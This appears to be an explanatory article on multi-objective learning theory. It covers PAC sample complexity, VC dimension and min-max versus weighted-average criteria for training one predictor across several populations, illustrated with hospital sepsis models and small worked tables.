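# Multi-objective learning: training one predictor for the lowest worst-case loss across several objectives

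## Background: hypotheses, losses and learning from samples

Multi-objective learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies how to train one predictor for several objectives at once. Each objective combines a population of cases with a loss function, which scores mistakes on those cases. The usual aim is to make the predictor's highest loss on any objective as low as possible. The problem arises wherever one model has to work for many groups of people, or in many institutions, whose data differ.

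For example, in 2018 the American software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis (organ damage that follows an infection), and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model and its successor at four health systems. They mainly measured the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The original model reached 0.84 at its best site and 0.65 at its worst. Sepsis occurred in 2.2% of hospital visits at one system and 7.1% at another. Epic's second version did better at every site, reaching between 0.82 and 0.92, but each site had first tuned it on its own past patients, so there were in effect four predictors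 instead of one.

We need some terms to define a good single predictor for all four, and they are easiest to learn with one hospital.

### Distributions, hypotheses and losses

A *data distribution* D is the probability law that generates cases, each of which is a pair (x, y). The input x might be a patient's age, pulse and blood results, and the label y is 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. D fixes how common each kind of patient is and how likely sepsis is for each kind, so two patients with identical records may have different outcomes. A second hospital with older or sicker patients has a different distribution. Nobody knows D, and a hospital has only the records of the patients it has seen.

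A *hypothesis*, or predictor, is a function h from inputs to predictions. A *hypothesis class* H is the set of hypotheses under consideration. Epic's first model came from the class of logistic regressions, which add up weighted measurements and convert the total into a risk. Its successor came from a richer class, in which each hypothesis combines many small decision trees.

A *loss function* measures how bad a prediction is for a given case. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The squared loss, (prediction − truth)^2, suits predictions of quantities, such as a baby's birth weight. A hospital that fears missed cases more than false alarms could assign a loss of 10 to a miss and 1 to a false alarm. This might change which hypothesis is best even though the distribution of patients is the same, so an objective needs both a distribution and a loss.

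The *expected loss* L(h) is the average loss of h over the whole distribution:

L(h) = E[loss of h on (x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Under the zero-one loss, L(h) is the error rate, the probability that h is wrong about the next patient. This is the quantity we care about, but we can't compute it because D is unknown.

### Learning from a sample

A learner (the training procedure) has a *training sample* of n cases drawn independently from D. It can compute the average loss of any hypothesis on those cases. *Empirical risk minimisation* means choosing the hypothesis in H with the lowest average loss on the sample.

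The method fails badly if H is too large. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates this with a newcomer to an island who has to learn from colour and softness which papayas taste good. One candidate rule gives every papaya in the sample its correct label and calls all other papayas bad. Its loss on the sample is zero, but if half the island's papayas are good, and no two match exactly in colour and softness, its error rate on new fruit is one half. This is *overfitting*. To avoid it, the learner fixes a limited class before looking at the data, for instance all rules of the form "good if the colour lies in this range and the softness in that one". However, a narrow class may contain no rule that fits the island well.

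A finite sample cannot guarantee a perfect choice of hypothesis, even from a sensible class, so the standard guarantee has two tolerances. The accuracy epsilon allows for fine detail that the sample misses. The failure probability delta allows for unrepresentative samples, such as a basket of only bad papayas from an island where most are good. A learner meets the guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the sample, it returns a hypothesis whose expected loss is at most epsilon above the lowest expected loss in H. Leslie Valiant introduced this kind of guarantee in 1984, and it is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning.

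The *sample complexity* of H is the smallest number of examples with which some learner can give this guarantee for every distribution. On easier distributions, a learner may need far fewer.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on whether we assume that some hypothesis in H has zero loss. This assumption defines the *realisable* case. Without it, in the *agnostic* case, the learner competes with the best hypothesis in H, however high its loss. The agnostic case is the realistic one for sepsis because no formula over routine measurements is always right.

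### Measuring the size of a class

For a finite class in the realisable case, the sample size follows from a short calculation. Suppose H has N hypotheses and one of them is perfect. Empirical risk minimisation then returns a hypothesis with no mistakes on the sample, and the danger is that a bad one, with error rate above epsilon, has made no mistakes by luck. On one case a bad hypothesis is right with probability at most 1 − epsilon. On n independent cases it is right every time with probability at most (1 − epsilon)^n, which is at most e^(−epsilon·n). There are at most N bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them gets through is at most N·e^(−epsilon·n). This falls to delta or below once

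n ≥ ln(N/delta) / epsilon.

With both tolerances at 5%, 199 examples are enough for a class of a thousand hypotheses, and 337 are enough for a million. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, so relatively few examples can be enough even for a very large class.

Most useful classes are infinite, however, and the formula doesn't help with them. For yes-or-no predictions, the right measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points yes or no, some hypothesis in the class produces exactly that labeling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

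A threshold hypothesis labels a number yes if it is at or above some cut-off t and no otherwise, like an alarm on a single blood reading. There are infinitely many such hypotheses. They can shatter any one point, since a cut-off below it gives yes and a cut-off above it gives no. They cannot shatter two points, because no cut-off gives yes for the smaller number and no for the larger, so thresholds have VC dimension 1.

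An interval classifier labels the numbers between two endpoints positive and all others negative. Intervals shatter the points 1 and 2, because an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. No interval contains the outer two of any three points without the middle one, so intervals have VC dimension 2.

In these examples d equals the number of adjustable settings, which is common but not always true. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of sine-wave rules with one setting and infinite VC dimension.

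If H shatters a set of 2n points and a learner sees the labels of n of them, every labelling of the other n is still consistent with some hypothesis in H, so the learner has no basis for predicting those labels. A class of infinite VC dimension is therefore not PAC learnable at any sample size. Every class of finite VC dimension can be PAC learned by empirical risk minimisation.

### How many examples one objective needs

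For a single distribution and the zero-one loss, up to logarithms and constant factors, a class of VC dimension d needs about

- d/epsilon examples in the realisable case,
- d/epsilon^2 examples in the agnostic case.

With d = 10 and epsilon = 0.01, that is a thousand against a hundred thousand.

An example with two coins shows where the square comes from. One lands heads 50% of the time, the other 55%, and the task is to tell which one is being tossed. In 100 tosses, the first gives about 50 heads and the second about 55, each give or take 5, so a count of 53 could easily come from either. The uncertainty in the proportion of heads shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving the gap between the coins quadruples the tosses needed. Bringing the chance of a wrong answer down to one in twenty takes about 1,100 tosses for a gap of 5 percentage points and about 4,300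 for a gap of 2.5.

Now suppose one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads 5% of the time. A single head identifies the second coin, and 59 tosses are enough for that coin to show one with 95% probability. If it lands heads only 2.5% of the time, 119 tosses are needed, about twice as many. A realisable learner, whose best hypothesis never errs, is in this situation, while an agnostic learner comparing hypotheses that err on 50% and 55% of cases can be in the earlier one.

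No method of analysing the tosses can avoid this. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) recalls the general rule that, up to a constant factor, the number of samples needed to tell two distributions apart is one over their squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much their probabilities differ. The squared distance is about the gap squared for coins at 50% and slightly above, and about the gap itself for coins at 0% and slightly above.

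The factor d appears because d shattered points can behave like d separate biased coins. Suppose each point is equally likely to be drawn, and its label is slightly biased toward yes or no. A learner has to find the direction of the bias for most of the points. This takes about 1/epsilon^2 examples per point, and the learner can't use the class to infer one point's bias from another's.

Random labels alone do not make the number of examples needed grow as 1/epsilon^2. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) describes a middle case with one distribution, where the best possible rule lies in H and chance flips each label with a probability bounded below one half. The number of examples needed there stays near d/epsilon. Growth as 1/epsilon^2 can also occur without random labels, because a fixed labelling can be indistinguishable from a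 random one when the rules in a class are too simple to follow it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical scans detailed enough to determine whether an abnormality is present, but by a rule too complicated to belong to H. It cites a 2014 result of Ben-David and Ruth Urner that, for every d, some class of VC dimension d still needs about d/epsilon^2 examples in this situation.

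Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, determined the sample requirement across the range between these two rates, up to constant factors. If the best hypothesis in H has error rate L*, the requirement is about L*·d/epsilon^2 + d/epsilon. With d and epsilon as before and L* = 5%, that comes to 6,000, far closer to the realisable end. The constant in their theorem is 200 million, so these formulas describe how the need for data grows but are useless for deciding how many patients to enrol.

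Bounds stated "up to logarithms" hide a difference between proper and improper learners that matters later. A *proper* learner must return a member of H, while an *improper* one may return any function, such as a majority vote among several members. In the realisable case, the classical analysis of empirical risk minimisation leaves an extra logarithmic factor, which *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed with an improper learner. Proper learners cannot avoid that factor in general. With one objective, then, requiring a proper learner increases the number of samples needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

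### From one objective to several

So far, success has meant an expected loss close to the lowest in H. With four hospitals, each hypothesis has four expected losses, so "the lowest in H" is no longer well defined. One hypothesis may be best in Cleveland and another in Atlanta. Training a separate predictor for each hospital avoids this conflict, but it takes about four times as much data and doesn't produce a single predictor for all four.

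Someone therefore has to decide how to combine several losses into one measure of success. The obvious way is to average them. A stricter standard compares the predictor's loss at each hospital with the lowest loss that any hypothesis could reach there, though there may be no single predictor that reaches the lowest loss at every hospital. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, use the min-max criterion, which compares the predictor's largest loss with the lowest value that any single hypothesis in H can achieve for its own largest loss. These standards can rank the same two predictors in opposite orders.

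## The formal problem: one predictor and a min-max criterion

The min-max criterion has a general definition that covers several populations, several losses, or both at once. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, build it from a set of data distributions, a set of loss functions with values between 0 and 1, and a hypothesis class H. Two hospitals and three losses, for example, make six objectives, one for each pairing. (The paper uses "objective" for the loss alone.) Number the objectives 1 to k, and write L_i(h) for the expected loss of h on objective i. A solution p is *epsilon-optimal* if

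max over i of L_i(p) ≤ min over h in H of [ max over i of L_i(h) ] + epsilon.

The left side is the *worst-case loss* of the learner's solution, the largest of its k expected losses. Low losses on some objectives do not offset a high loss on another, so a solution with a loss of 0.01 on each of nine objectives and 0.5 on the tenth has a worst-case loss of 0.5.

On the right side, the inner maximum is the largest loss of a given hypothesis across the k objectives, and the outer minimum is the smallest of these values over all hypotheses in H. The result is *OPT*, the lowest worst-case loss that any single hypothesis in H achieves. The order of "min" and "max" matters because having the minimum on the outside means the same h must be used for all k objectives. If the maximum were on the outside, a different hypothesis could be chosen for each objective, and the benchmark might be a number that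 no single predictor can reach.

As in ordinary PAC learning, the inequality must hold with probability at least 1 − delta. With one distribution and one loss, both maxima disappear, leaving the agnostic guarantee for a single objective.

The solution is called p instead of h because it may be a probability distribution over H, in which case L_i(p) is the expected loss of a hypothesis drawn at random from p. The benchmark, OPT, is defined over single members of H, so a randomised solution can sometimes do better. Haghtalab and colleagues say they usually prefer a deterministic solution.

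### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose that H contains only three hypotheses and that the two objectives are the error rates at two hospitals.

| Hypothesis | Loss on objective 1 | Loss on objective 2 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| h2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| h3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The smallest number in the last column is 0.4, so OPT = 0.4 and h3 achieves it. At a tolerance of epsilon = 0.1, h3 is the only epsilon-optimal member of H. At epsilon = 0.2 all three qualify, so the guarantee no longer distinguishes between them.

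OPT is 0.4 because the two hospitals conflict and no hypothesis in H suits both, even though each hospital has a hypothesis that makes no mistakes there. Adding a hypothesis to H never raises OPT, and adding an objective never lowers it. An extra objective can also change which hypothesis is best. Suppose a third hospital joins, where h1 and h2 have a loss of 0.5 and h3 has a loss of 0.7. OPT rises to 0.6, and h3 goes from best to worst.

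### Many distributions, many losses, or both

Most of the theory concerns *multi-distribution learning*, the case of one loss and k distributions. Several research groups arrived at this case after starting from different problems.

*Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) considers k hospitals that serve different patients and want to use the same classifier for a disease. It assumes that some hypothesis in H labels every patient at every hospital correctly, so OPT is 0 and the criterion becomes an error rate of at most epsilon at each hospital.

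In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) considered *federated learning*, in which a central server trains one model on data that stay on many phones or other devices. The standard method minimises the average loss over the pooled data. But a phone may take part only when it is charging or has a connection, so the training data may not resemble the data on which the model will be used. Mohri and colleagues therefore sought a model with low loss on every mixture of the devices' data distributions.

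Minimizing the worst-case loss over all mixtures of the clients is equivalent to the min-max criterion. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its parts, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and a mixture that consists entirely of the worst client reaches that largest loss. In the table, if a share s of patients comes from the second hospital, h1 has a loss of 0.6s, which is highest at s = 1. Mohri and colleagues also allow the learner to rule out some mixtures. If s is known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst-case loss of h1 falls to 0.36, which is lower than that of h3.

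Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the criterion to large neural networks under the name *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). Their distributions are groups within one training set. In one of their datasets, waterbirds appear mostly against water and landbirds mostly against land, so a network can score well by recognising the background. Combining bird type with background type gives four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so it would barely affect the average loss over all images.

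In *On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) brought these three problems together as multi-distribution learning and let each distribution have its own loss function.

The opposite case has one distribution and several losses. In *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) observed that people usually add their losses together with fixed weights, although their preferences are often unknown or hard to express that way. They instead trained one model for the worst possible weighting, which by the same argument about mixtures means minimizing the largest single loss. Multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match outcome frequencies within many groups, also fits this case, with a separate loss for each way of being miscalibrated.

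Both sets can be large at once. In *Panprediction*, Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025) describe a hospital system in which an intensive care doctor cares about the zero-one loss and an actuary cares about the squared loss, each for a different, possibly overlapping, group of patients. Their solution goes beyond the definition above because each user converts one shared probability into the prediction that suits their loss, and the benchmark is the best hypothesis for that loss and group. For the min-max version, an algorithm in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) handles every combination of k distributions and R losses. Going from one loss to R losses multiplies the number of examples it needs only by a power of log R.

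The losses can also apply a stricter standard by comparing a predictor with the best one for each population. In slides for a talk, Nika Haghtalab listed *multi-group learning* as the case in which the distributions are subpopulations and the losses measure the gap to the lowest achievable loss. The worst-case loss is then the largest such gap.

### When the distribution changes every round

In all these cases the distributions stay fixed and the learner outputs one solution at the end. The *online* version runs for T rounds. In each round the learner picks a hypothesis, or a probability distribution over hypotheses, and then the environment chooses that round's data distribution, which may be the one on which the learner's pick does worst. For each loss function we average the learner's loss over the rounds, and the learner tries to keep the largest of these averages low.

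OPT is a poor benchmark for this problem. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of rain every day and want to avoid a systematic error in either direction. If a rainy day counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, one loss is the outcome minus the forecast, which is positive on average when the forecasts are too low, and the other is the forecast minus the outcome. The larger of the two averages is the size of the bias. Any fixed forecast has a bias of at least 0.5 either in a climate where it always rains or in one where it never does, so OPT, the min-max value, is 0.5. A forecaster can achieve that by saying 50% every day without looking at the weather.

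Now reverse the order and let the hypothesis depend on the distribution. In a climate where it rains on a fraction q of days, the forecast q has no bias. This is true for every q, so even the hardest climate has a value of 0. Haghtalab and colleagues accordingly use a *max-min* benchmark for the online problem:

max over D of [ min over h in H of ( max over losses of the expected loss of h on D ) ].

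When the environment can choose any distribution, there may be no hypothesis that is good for all of them, and a min-max benchmark would then be too easy to meet.

The forecaster can't guarantee a benchmark of 0 in a single round, because it has to forecast before the outcome is known. If it forecasts 30% and it rains, the error is 0.7. Over many rounds, however, errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the forecaster says 0% on the first day and then always forecasts the previous day's outcome, 100% after a rainy day and 0% after a dry one. In the sum of outcome minus forecast over T days, each day's outcome is added once and then subtracted as the next day's forecast. Only the last day's outcome remains, which is 0 or 1, so the average bias is at most 1/T whatever the weather.

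Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2021), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, proved a general result of this kind for d losses with values between −1 and 1, each convex in the learner's action and concave in the environment's. Over T rounds, the learner can keep its largest average loss within 4·√(ln d / T) of the average max-min value of the rounds. With two losses and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.033. They also note that, in general, no learner can guarantee a gap that shrinks to zero relative to the best fixed action in hindsight.

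Persistent errors can also go unnoticed when they cancel over a long period. *Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning* (Kaur, Gibbs and Jordan, 2026) gives the example of labels that are all 1 in the first half of the rounds and all 0 in the second. A constant prediction of 1/2 has no overall bias, but it is too low by 1/2 in every round of the first half and too high by 1/2 in every round of the second. The paper's method aims for low error within every interval of a chosen length. The paper tests it on predictions of whether hourly electricity demand at a US utility in 2011 would exceed 150 megawatts, aiming to remove bias within each of five temperature ranges. The method's weekly error stayed close to zero, while a version without local adaptation had much larger errors at many points in the year.

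### Pareto optimisation

"Multi-objective" also names an older field that usually looks for a set of solutions instead of one. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveys its use with neural networks. One solution *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A solution that no other dominates is *Pareto optimal*, and the *Pareto set* contains all such solutions. In the table, no hypothesis dominates any other, so all three are Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality gives no reason to choose between them, but the min-max criterion selects h3.

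Having the whole set is useful when people want different trade-offs. Chen and colleagues give the example of language models, where safety might matter most in a customer service application and factual accuracy might matter most in an educational tool. Some methods in their survey produce a handful of Pareto-optimal models for users to choose from, and others learn to generate a model on demand for any stated preference. The survey also covers methods that return one balanced model, which are closer to the problem here.

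A min-max solution is always weakly Pareto optimal. No other hypothesis can have a lower loss on every objective, because its worst-case loss would then be lower too. But another hypothesis may have a lower loss on some objectives and the same loss on the rest. Suppose H also contained a hypothesis h4 with losses of 0.4 and 0.1. It would dominate h3, but the min-max criterion would rank them equally because both have a worst-case loss of 0.4. If only one hypothesis achieves OPT, that hypothesis is fully Pareto optimal because no such tie can occur.

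*Tchebycheff scalarisation* measures each loss from a reference value, usually the best possible, multiplies it by a preference weight, and minimises the largest product. The min-max criterion corresponds to equal weights. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that a solution is Pareto optimal in the weaker sense exactly when it is the minimiser for some choice of weights. In the table, with weights that sum to 1, the minimiser is h1 when the weight on the second objective is below 0.4, h3 when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and h2 when it is above 0.6.

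### One shared predictor or one for each population

Requiring a single predictor can increase the loss. If each hospital in the table could use its own predictor, the first would use h1, the second would use h2, and neither would make any mistakes. Blum and colleagues call this the *personalised* setting, and they call the setting with a common predictor *centralised*. Their example of personalised learning is a chain of department stores that share sales data so that each branch can decide what to stock. The number of predictors is a separate choice from the benchmark. Hanashiro and colleagues, for instance, compare personalised learners with both a min-max benchmark and the lowest error possible on each distribution.

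Personalised learning is easier because different populations can get different hypotheses. Blum and colleagues' algorithm assumes, as before, that some hypothesis in H has zero error on every population. It trains one hypothesis on pooled data from all k populations until its average error is at most epsilon/4. The hypothesis must then have error at most epsilon/2 on at least half of the populations, since otherwise the average would be higher. The algorithm uses fresh examples to find populations where the hypothesis does well, assigns it to them, and repeats the process on the rest. The number of populations left at least halves each time, so about log k rounds are enough.

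Simply taking a vote of these hypotheses doesn't give a suitable single predictor, because a hypothesis from a late round may do badly on populations that left early, which the algorithm has stopped sampling. The centralised algorithm therefore keeps sampling from every population. It trains a number of hypotheses that grows with log k, until on each population at least 60% of them are reliable, meaning that their error is at most epsilon/6, and then it returns their majority vote. The vote is wrong about a patient only if at least half of the hypotheses are wrong. At most 40% are unreliable on that patient's population, so at least 10% of the total must be reliable hypotheses that made a mistake. That is at least a sixth of the reliable ones. Because each reliable hypothesis has an error of at most epsilon/6, this can happen for at most a fraction epsilon of patients. The vote may lie outside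 H, so the learner is improper.

Awasthi and colleagues identify the same difficulty when no hypothesis is perfect. The main obstacle in the centralised setting is combining hypotheses that are each nearly optimal for a different distribution, and personalisation removes this obstacle.

However, personalisation is possible only if we know which population a new case comes from. Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training example has a group label but new examples do not. A new photograph of a bird has no label for whether the background is misleading, so one network has to serve all four groups.

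## Why an averaged objective can hide the worst case

To train one predictor for several populations, we need a single quantity to minimise. The usual choice is a weighted average of the losses, also known as *linear scalarisation*:

w_1·L_1(h) + w_2·L_2(h) + ... + w_k·L_k(h),

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Ordinary training on pooled data uses such an average even if nobody chose any weights, because each population counts in proportion to its share of the cases. A predictor with a low average can still have a high worst-case loss. Sometimes better weights fix this, and sometimes no weights do.

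### Small groups count for little

Suppose one hospital supplies 90% of the patients and another supplies 10%. Predictor A has a loss of 0.02 at the large hospital and 0.40 at the small one, and predictor B has a loss of 0.15 at both. A's average loss is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058, which is lower than B's 0.15, so training on the pooled data selects A. If these losses are error rates, A is wrong about roughly 6% of all patients, but about 2% of those at the large hospital and 40% of those at the small one.

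An average loss limits the worst case only weakly. If k objectives have equal weights and nonnegative losses that average a, the largest loss is at most k·a, which it reaches when all the loss falls on one objective. An average of 0.05 over ten objectives therefore allows a loss of 0.5 on one of them. With unequal weights, the limit for an objective of weight w is a/w. In the waterbird dataset, a network could misclassify every waterbird on land and still have an average training error of only 1.2%.

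The limit that the average places on the worst-case loss is more useful when very low averages are possible. If some hypothesis has zero loss on all k objectives, a learner can guarantee a worst-case loss of at most epsilon by pushing the equally weighted average down to epsilon/k. If the best achievable average is 0.05, the learner can't do this for any epsilon below 0.05k.

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, illustrate the problem with a linear classifier and a population with a majority and a minority group. Minimising the average loss gave 97% accuracy on the majority and 58% on the minority. Training the same kind of model to minimise the worst-case loss gave 83% and 82%. The first classifier has higher overall accuracy whenever the majority makes up more than about 63% of cases.

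A group's share of the data can also shrink because of the model's own mistakes. Voice assistants, for example, often misrecognize minority accents. Speakers who get poor results may stop using the product and contribute fewer recordings, so their errors count for even less in the average loss when the company trains the next version.

Changing the weights solves the problem in the two-hospital example. With equal weights, A averages 0.21 and B averages 0.15, so training selects B. It selects B whenever the weight on the small hospital is above about 0.34.

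### Solutions that no weighting selects

In the earlier table, h1 has losses of 0 and 0.6, h2 has losses of 0.6 and 0, and h3 has a loss of 0.4 on both objectives. With weight 1 − s on the first objective and s on the second, the average losses are 0.6s for h1, 0.6(1 − s) for h2 and 0.4 for h3. Since s and 1 − s can't both exceed one half, at least one of h1 and h2 has an average of 0.3 or less. No weighting therefore selects h3, although it has the lowest worst-case loss.

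We can plot each hypothesis as a point, with its loss on objective 1 on the horizontal axis and its loss on objective 2 on the vertical axis. For fixed weights, all points with the same average loss lie on a straight line, and lower averages correspond to parallel lines closer to the origin. Minimising the average means finding the line closest to the origin that still passes through a hypothesis.

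A rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose their *convex hull*. The sliding line always last touches the hull on its lower-left edge, so a weighted average can only select hypotheses on that edge. For the hypotheses in the table, this edge is the segment from h1 to h2, which passes through (0.3, 0.3). The point for h3, at (0.4, 0.4), lies above and to the right of the segment, so no weighted average can select it.

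If h3 had a loss of 0.28 on both objectives, it would lie below the segment, and any s between about 0.47 and 0.53 would select it. If its two losses are equal and between 0.3 and 0.6, no weighting selects it, even though it has the lowest worst-case loss of the three.

The min-max criterion can find h3 because it replaces the straight line with a square, whose corner can reach into a dent in the set of points where a straight line can't. The hypotheses with a worst-case loss of at most c are those inside a square of side c with one corner at the origin. If we shrink the square until only one hypothesis is left, that hypothesis is h3.

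Researchers have long known about this limit. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) cites a standard convex optimisation textbook for it, and describes it as a restriction to the convex part of the *Pareto front*, the set of loss combinations that Pareto-optimal solutions achieve. It is less clear whether the front has dents for models that people train, or only in small invented tables.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a simple linear neural network that performs k prediction tasks on the same inputs. A shared layer compresses each input to q numbers, and each task has its own output layer that combines those numbers into a prediction. If q is at least k, the network can fit every task as well as a separate linear model could, so the tasks don't conflict. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for the shared layer. For q = 1, Hu and colleagues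 showed that the achievable combinations of losses form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. Dents appear where the surfaces cross, and the solutions that treat the tasks evenly can lie in these dents.

They also found that, for q = 1, weighted averages reach the whole Pareto front if the signs of the tasks' best linear predictors can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. (Flipping is harmless because a task's output layer can multiply by −1.) Otherwise, under mild technical assumptions, weighted averages miss part of the front. A suitable choice of flips always exists for two tasks, but not always for three. Suppose A is positively correlated with B and with C, but B and C are negatively correlated. Flipping one task's predictor changes the signs of two of the three correlations, so at least one negative correlation always remains.

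This condition rarely holds when there are many tasks. If the signs of the correlations were independent coin flips, it would hold with probability 1/2 for three tasks, 1/8 for four and 1/64 for five. Hu and colleagues derive a similar rate of decline for predictors drawn at random from a symmetric distribution.

Hu and colleagues then tested three tasks that violate the condition, predicting the torques of robot arms from their position, velocity and acceleration. They trained models with 100,000 random weightings of the task losses. The solutions clustered where the model did well on only one or two tasks, leaving much of the middle of the Pareto front empty. Two methods designed for several objectives found balanced solutions there. These results are for a shared layer of width 1, which is an extreme bottleneck. They obtained a similar condition for q = k − 1, but did not analyse widths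 between 1 and k − 1 or nonlinear networks.

### The hardest weights can select the wrong hypothesis

Training with the most pessimistic weights can still return a hypothesis with the highest worst-case loss. These are the weights for which the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves is highest. In the table, the lowest average is the smaller of 0.6s and 0.6(1 − s), which peaks at 0.3 when s = 1/2. At those weights, h1 and h2 minimise the average, and both have a worst-case loss of 0.6, the highest in the table.

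Adjusting the weights step by step doesn't help either. Suppose an algorithm trains a predictor, raises the weight of the hospital with the higher loss, and trains again. While s is below one half, training returns h1, which does badly at the second hospital, so the algorithm raises s. Once s passes one half, training returns h2, which does badly at the first hospital, so the algorithm lowers s. It alternates between h1 and h2 and never returns h3. Słowik and Bottou describe the same kind of jump for smooth losses, where raising a weight past some threshold removes one minimum and sends the algorithm to another.

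The value of 0.3 is still useful as a lower bound on OPT. For any weights, the lowest achievable average is at most the average of a min-max hypothesis, which is at most that hypothesis's largest loss, OPT. So if no hypothesis in H averages below 0.3 under some weights, none has a worst-case loss below 0.3. Here OPT is 0.4, and the difference of 0.1 is called the *duality gap*. When the gap is zero, every min-max solution minimises the average under the hardest weights. When it is positive, some weights may still select a min-max solution, but this is not guaranteed. For instance, if h3 had losses of 0.1 and 0.4, a weight of 0.4 on the second objective would select it, although the gap would be about 0.13.

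### The worst case as the worst weighting

Weighted averages and the worst-case loss are more closely related than these failures suggest. For any fixed hypothesis h,

max over i of L_i(h) = max over weights of [ w_1·L_1(h) + ... + w_k·L_k(h) ].

This follows from the earlier argument about mixtures of phones. The min-max problem is therefore the same as

min over h of [ max over weights of the weighted average ].

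Training with the hardest weights solves max over weights of [ min over h of the weighted average ], which is the min-max problem with the two operations swapped. In the min-max problem, the weights can depend on the hypothesis. With the order swapped, the weights are fixed first, and the hypothesis can then be chosen to do well on the objectives with the most weight.

When the objectives are populations, we can read the weights as proportions in a mixed population. This works only if the loss is an average over cases, as *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes in deriving the result for group DRO. Some common performance measures are not averages of this kind, including the one in the sepsis study, which depends on how patients with and without sepsis rank against each other. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.3 to sepsis patients and 0.1 to others at one hospital, and 0.7 and 0.5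 at a second. It ranks patients perfectly within each hospital. But if we pool equal numbers from both, the sepsis patients from the first hospital score below the patients without sepsis from the second, and the measure falls from 1 at each hospital to 0.75 for the pooled group.

### When some weighting is enough

Słowik and Bottou showed how much of the equivalence holds without special assumptions about the shape of the losses. Their first theorem assumes only that there are finitely many distributions and that the losses change smoothly with the model's parameters. Under these assumptions, at any local minimum of the worst-case loss, some weighted average of the losses has zero slope in every direction. Otherwise, moving in some direction would lower all the losses at once, including the largest, so the point could not be a minimum.

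Training may not find the point even if the average has zero slope there, because a maximum also has zero slope. In the paper's example, the model has one parameter v, and the two losses are tanh(1 + v) and tanh(1 − v), plus a tiny term that keeps v from growing without limit. (The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.) The larger of the two losses is smallest at v = 0, where both are 0.76. The equally weighted average has zero slope there, but v = 0 is its maximum. At v = 2 the average is only 0.12, although one of the losses has risen to nearly 1. This is a smooth version of the table, with v = 0 corresponding to h3.

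This difficulty doesn't arise if each loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Every point where a convex function has zero slope is a global minimum, so some weighting of the losses has the min-max solution among its minimisers. For example, the usual training loss for a logistic regression, such as Epic's first sepsis model, is convex. Some reweighting of patients from several health systems therefore has the model with the lowest worst-case loss across those systems among its minimisers. This argument doesn't cover the error rate, which is not convex.

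Equal weights often fail to minimize the worst-case loss, even in convex problems. Suppose patients with identical records stay exactly two days at one hospital, and three days on average, with a variance of 0.2, at another. A model predicts a stay of 2 + a days for all of them, so the expected squared losses are a^2 and (1 − a)^2 + 0.2. With weight s on the second hospital and 1 − s on the first, a = s minimizes the weighted average loss. Equal weights give a = 0.5 and losses of 0.25 and 0.45. A weight of 0.6 on the second hospital gives a = 0.6 and a loss of 0.36 at both, which is the min-max solution. The lowest achievable weighted average is also 0.36 at this weight, and it is smaller for any other s.

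With convex losses, the min-max solution minimises some weighted average of the losses, but other solutions may minimise that average too. Minimising the average is therefore guaranteed to find the min-max solution only if the minimiser is unique. Suppose we allow randomised solutions in the table, picking h2 with probability t and h1 otherwise. The losses become 0.6t and 0.6(1 − t), which are convex in t. With equal weights, the average is 0.3 for every t. The worst-case loss is lowest at t = 1/2, where it is 0.3, but a learner that minimises the average could equally well return t = 0, which is h1 and has a worst-case loss of 0.6.

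The same distinction appears in reinforcement learning, where a *policy* chooses actions over time. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite a proof that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may choose actions at random, and give an example where this fails for deterministic policies. They also found that even with random choices, the weights sometimes give poor control over which policy results.

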